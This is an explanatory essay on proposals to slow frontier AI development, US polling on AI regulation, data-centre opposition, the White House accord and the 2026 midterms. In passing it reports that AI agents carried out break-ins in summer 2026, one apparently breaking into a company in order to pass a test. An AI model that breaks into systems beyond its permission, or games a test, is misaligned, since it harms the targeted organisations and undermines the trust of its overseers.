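In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work can keep up. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that democratic governments and the industry regulate the pace together, and that the US coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), but their endorsements did not commit them to a particular speed.

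*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) set out what a law should contain. Companies would assess risks before they train a frontier model, use it internally or release it. Government testers or licensed auditors would examine models, and regulators could block training or use. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators. Regulators could hold back models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei gave no figures for the thresholds. Companies that obeyed the rules would still be liable for negligence, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

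The remaining element is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. A much more capable model would not be allowed to help develop the next generation for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. Amodei compares this to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a reactor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself.

A required three-month wait between model generations would slow development by a larger share as research became faster. If a generation takes four months to build, the wait reduces the pace by a little under half. If AI shortens the building time to one month, the same wait reduces it by three-quarters. The wait would therefore have the most effect when people would otherwise have the least time to study each model. The exemption for safety research is a weakness, because a model that writes better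 software for safety researchers also writes better software for everyone else at the lab, and an inspector would struggle to tell the two kinds of work apart.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also thinks the rules would let the leading companies, which have many lawyers, shut out newcomers. Amodei partly answers this by exempting smaller companies, but a company that grew to compete with Anthropic would face the full cost just as it caught up. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, having sold shares to the public eleven days before the essay appeared. That is a reason to check the proposal carefully, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

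Other critics think the proposal is too weak. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. On this view, a company that races to build powerful AI to set an example encourages others to race too, and an example that isn't good enough doesn't make up for that.

China is the hardest part of the competitive problem. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether because he doesn't want authoritarian states to develop powerful AI first. An American law would bind every American company equally, so none would lose ground to another by obeying it. But he puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months, and a 90-day wait for each generation of models could use up that lead within a few generations unless China also slowed down. He would preserve the lead with chip controls and limits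 on China's remote access to data centres. Whether that is enough depends on how well officials can enforce those controls and whether the Chinese government comes to see an accident with its own models as a danger to itself.

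## Public support for limits on AI

Amodei's proposal would need a law, and Congress is more likely to pass one if voters want it. In polls, Americans favor such a law by wide margins. But the margins depend on how the question is worded, and few pollsters asked the same question before and after the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026, so it is hard to tell how much those incidents changed opinion.

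### Polls in the autumn of 2026

Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,277 American adults over four days ending on 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. In the same poll, 55 per cent called slowing AI development a good thing, 13 per cent called it a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer. Since 69 per cent had followed the news that AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown, some respondents may have been agreeing with the companies rather than trying to restrain them.

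Other pollsters found similar majorities that month. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September and found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). AP-NORC, a polling centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September and found that 64 per cent think AI is developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults on 24–27 September and found that 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

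Small differences in wording produce very different figures. In the Reuters poll, 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, 11 per cent thought the effect was positive, and the other half gave neither answer. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, nearly everyone took a side, with 57 per cent calling AI bad for society and 42 per cent calling it good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Among people who took a side, 22 per cent were positive in the Reuters poll and 42 per cent in the ABC poll. Answers about human extinction vary even more. Quinnipiac found 73 per cent concerned that future AI could threaten humanity's existence, but only 33 per cent of ABC's respondents saw a high risk of extinction, so many people evidently worry about extinction without thinking it likely.

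Americans are also more worried about AI than people in most other countries surveyed. Pew Research Center polled 25 countries in the spring of 2025. In the median country, 34 per cent of people were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with about 50 per cent in the US and Italy and 16 per cent in South Korea. The poll took place more than a year before the break-ins, so it can't show how people elsewhere reacted to them.

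### Whether the incidents changed opinion

Only questions that are asked repeatedly can show a change in opinion. The table gives four of these. Two are from *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. Another is from the Quinnipiac poll, as covered in Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

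| Question | Pollster | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a negative effect on society | Reuters/Ipsos | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 |
| Want more regulation of AI | Navigator | 60%, December 2025 | 66%, October 2026 |
| AI is among the top five priorities for the president and Congress | Navigator | 7%, December 2025 | 21%, October 2026 |
| Would oppose a data centre in their community | Quinnipiac | 65%, March 2026 | 72%, September 2026 |

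The first change may be chance. The Reuters poll has a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is

$$\sqrt{3^2 + 3^2} \approx 4.2$$

points, which is more than the change. In any case, Hugging Face had disclosed the July break-in before either poll. A different series of polls shows no movement at all over a longer period. In October 2026, 62 per cent of voters feared that AI could get out of control, about the same as in August 2025.

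The clearest change is in the share of people who treat AI as a priority. In Navigator's polls, that share rose by only 4 points between December and August, then by 5 points in each of the next two months. In September, Amodei called for a slower pace, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the danger of extinction, and OpenAI paused its training again. This timing fits Mazur's argument that concern follows the amount of reporting better than the idea that people reacted to the July attack itself. But the news was partly about that attack, and candidates were campaigning on AI at the same time, so the polls can't separate these causes.

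Most Americans already supported regulating AI before the incidents. In the spring of 2025 Gallup found that 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Gallup's wording differs from Quinnipiac's, so we can't measure a trend from the two polls.

An experiment could isolate the effect of an accident by describing it to some respondents and not to others. No such experiment on AI agents seems to have been published. The nearest work is on simpler systems. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people bet on forecasts by either a statistical model or a person. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. But the experiment measured whether people would use a tool, and someone can avoid a tool without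 wanting the government to restrict it.

The motoring association AAA polled American drivers about self-driving cars before and after two fatal crashes in March 2018. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and a few days later a driver died in a Tesla that was steering itself. The share of drivers who would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car was 78 per cent in early 2017, 63 per cent in late 2017, 73 per cent in April 2018 and 71 per cent in early 2019. The figure had already changed by 15 points during 2017, so the rise after the crashes may not be the lasting reaction it looks like.

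### Data centres, electricity and jobs

Much of the anger at AI is about its effects on the environment and daily life rather than misuse or accidents. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, 65 per cent opposed data centres in their communities. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that when people were asked to explain their views in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of utilities. Only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or its industry. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's environmental effects had also grown over the previous year.

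The 7-point rise in the table's Quinnipiac row is poor evidence that people had become more afraid of AI agents, because electricity prices had surged in the meantime and many people blamed data centres.

Worry about jobs is another rival explanation. In the ABC poll, 65 per cent saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. Navigator found that 49 per cent of people who felt uneasy about their own finances or the economy were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29 per cent of those who felt confident. Some of this may reflect general pessimism. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard little anger about any specific thing AI had done. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that voters told him they felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control.

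People's reasons for opposing data centres matter for governance because they affect what would satisfy them. Some opponents would stop objecting if a data centre's owner paid for its power and water, but the models run there would be just as easy to misuse.

### Fear of people and fear of machines

Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about future AI threatening humanity, according to Brian O'Neill, an associate dean at Quinnipiac, commenting on the university's poll. But CBS News found that most Americans also worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

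People probably worry more about misuse than about AI acting by itself because misuse seems more likely to happen. Slovic's work on dread might have led us to expect the opposite, since a machine that acts by itself is both unfamiliar and hard to control. But almost everyone has received a fraudulent email, and a criminal's motives are easy to understand, whereas an agent that breaks into a company to pass a test is hard to picture. The ABC poll fits this explanation, with 73 per cent seeing a high risk that AI will hack secure systems, more than twice the share who see a high risk of extinction. However, "AI hacking" could mean a criminal using a tool or an agent acting alone, so the question doesn't separate misuse from accidents. Navigator's list of concerns has the same problem, because it puts scams, weapons and AI threatening humanity in one category.

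Public support may last longer for limits on AI developers than for controls on users, such as identity checks, tiered access and tougher penalties for hackers. People worry more about misuse than about the accidents that limits on developers prevent, which should favour controls on users, but ordinary users would have to put up with some of those controls. A person who supports vetting in general may object to sending a passport scan to a chatbot company, and after the attacks of 2001 people's willingness to give up liberties faded within a year or so. Containment, outside evaluators and pauses mainly burden companies, and 74 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents said they didn't trust the people who lead those companies. The comparison is an inference, since the polls asked about rules in general and not about each control.

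Independent standards are the easiest control to support because they can cover both dangers. When Navigator asked people to pick up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48 per cent picked independent experts outside government and industry, 33 per cent a new federal agency and 21 per cent AI companies. Support for an agency is much higher when people are asked about it directly. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies in which 74 per cent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Most people seem willing to accept an agency, but far fewer put it among the regulators they would trust most.

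### China and the benefits people might lose

The usual argument against a slowdown is that China would catch up. Reuters and Ipsos made people choose, and 73 per cent said it was more important for the US to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23 per cent chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. Quinnipiac asked about the two goals separately. Safety before innovation got 81 per cent, and 69 per cent thought it important to stay ahead of China. At least

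$$81 + 69 - 100 = 50$$

per cent must have agreed with both. Many people see no conflict between the goals, or would rather not have to choose.

The forced choice suggests that people usually prefer safety when they have to choose, but "safely and responsibly" is an easy phrase to agree with. A harder test would be to tell respondents that a three-month wait might let China build the stronger model first. Competition with other countries is also a more partisan issue. AP-NORC found that Democrats' and Republicans' views diverged on it, whereas similar shares of both wanted the government to keep AI under human control.

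Losing AI's benefits might reduce support more. Quinnipiac's respondents backed safety standards even if they slowed development, but slower development is abstract. Half of Navigator's respondents named health and science among the things that made them most hopeful about AI, and they might be less supportive of standards that delayed a cancer treatment. In the ABC poll, 50 per cent said AI was good for them personally, including many who must have thought it bad for society. Limits could take away something they use every day. Still, 62 per cent of frequent AI users in the Navigator poll wanted more regulation.

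### The White House accord

President Trump responded with a voluntary agreement instead of a law. On 29 September 2026, he and technology executives announced measures that include outside safety assessments of models and stricter internal controls. Six companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The outside assessments come closest to what the public says it wants. But a company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty, and the value of an assessment depends on who chooses the assessor and what the assessor may publish. The nuclear utilities' institute was also voluntary, but a federal regulator could shut down its members' plants. An opinion piece in The Business Times, *大型科技公司不应单方面决定公众将承担哪些人工智能风险*, argues that Congress should make the companies' September promises legally binding.

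### Why Congress had not acted

In mid-September, lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI than before, but McDaniel saw no quick way forward (*Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026). The House was in recess until November, and Trump favoured fast development. By 2 December there was still no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

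One obstacle is a dispute over preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws. Technology companies want one national standard so that they don't have to follow fifty sets of rules. Their opponents fear that Congress would replace strong state laws with a weak federal one. The industry's position lost in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The trade group CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but nearly all of that is extra tax revenue that depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses adopt AI.

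The administration then tried to override state AI laws without an act of Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order in December 2025, a White House framework in March 2026 and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement in July.

The leading bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require developers of the largest models to report incidents and undergo independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The original version would have stopped states from adding their own requirements in those areas. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would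 keep stronger state laws in place. This would make the bill more acceptable to Democrats, but Obernolte had not agreed to it and may withdraw his sponsorship.

### Money and votes in the midterms

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI rules. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and is backed by the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million. Public First, which Anthropic partly funds, spent more than $63 million to promote stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. These success rates are weak evidence of which cause was more popular, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats.

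Competitive races are more informative. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. However, much of that money came from the cryptocurrency industry, and Democrats were winning almost everywhere.

Leading the Future's best-known success came in June, when it spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary. Public First spent $15 million supporting him. The victory also cost Leading the Future a planned $25 million donation from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who dropped it after his employees protested. According to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), the two networks had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested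 general-election races by late October.

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Estimates of how much AI contributed depend on the question pollsters asked. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports an NBC exit poll in which 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. A post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, found that AI drove 1 per cent of votes, the lowest of any issue on its list. Both results can be true, because a voter worried about electricity bills could name the cost of living as the main issue and still count data centres as a major factor.

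Local ballots were less ambiguous, with opponents of data centres winning 40 of 41 contests. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. These results are strong evidence about where people want data centres, but keeping one out of a town does not limit what a model trained elsewhere can do.

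The new Congress can hold hearings and demand documents without the president's consent, but passing a law is much harder. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Trump has threatened to veto AI bills he disagrees with. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House. In Navigator's poll, 61 per cent of Republican voters want more regulation, but Republicans are less alarmed than Democrats. In a September poll reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 53 per cent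 of Democrats.

Limits on chip sales to China are the closest to becoming law, and they appeal both to people who fear AI and to people who want the United States to beat China in developing it. States may act sooner than Congress. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and a Republican legislator in Utah plans to reintroduce a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents.

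### Comparison with nuclear power

Public opinion on AI resembles opinion on nuclear power in some respects. People object most to a plant or data centre near their own homes, and these objections began before the best-known accidents. Many would accept either technology under stricter rules. Distrust of both industries is high, although nuclear operators lost trust by playing down an accident, while AI executives have been warning the public about their own products.

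Public opinion of AI has so far shown no clear equivalent to the sudden fall and partial recovery in support for nuclear power after Three Mile Island. Americans were wary of AI before the summer, and no single event sharply changed their views. The agents' break-ins killed nobody and forced nobody to leave home, and new incidents kept appearing before concern about the last one could fade. Unlike nuclear reactors, AI is also something voters use themselves, and frequent users are much more hopeful about it than people who rarely or never use it. Using AI might reduce anxiety over time, or it might give more people direct experience of an agent doing something they didn't ask for.

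Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the 2001 attacks, but the new Congress will not meet until January 2027, more than five months after the attack on Hugging Face. By the same point after the Three Mile Island accident, support for new reactors had mostly recovered. If concern about AI fades as quickly, legislators will have more time to write careful rules but less pressure to pass them.
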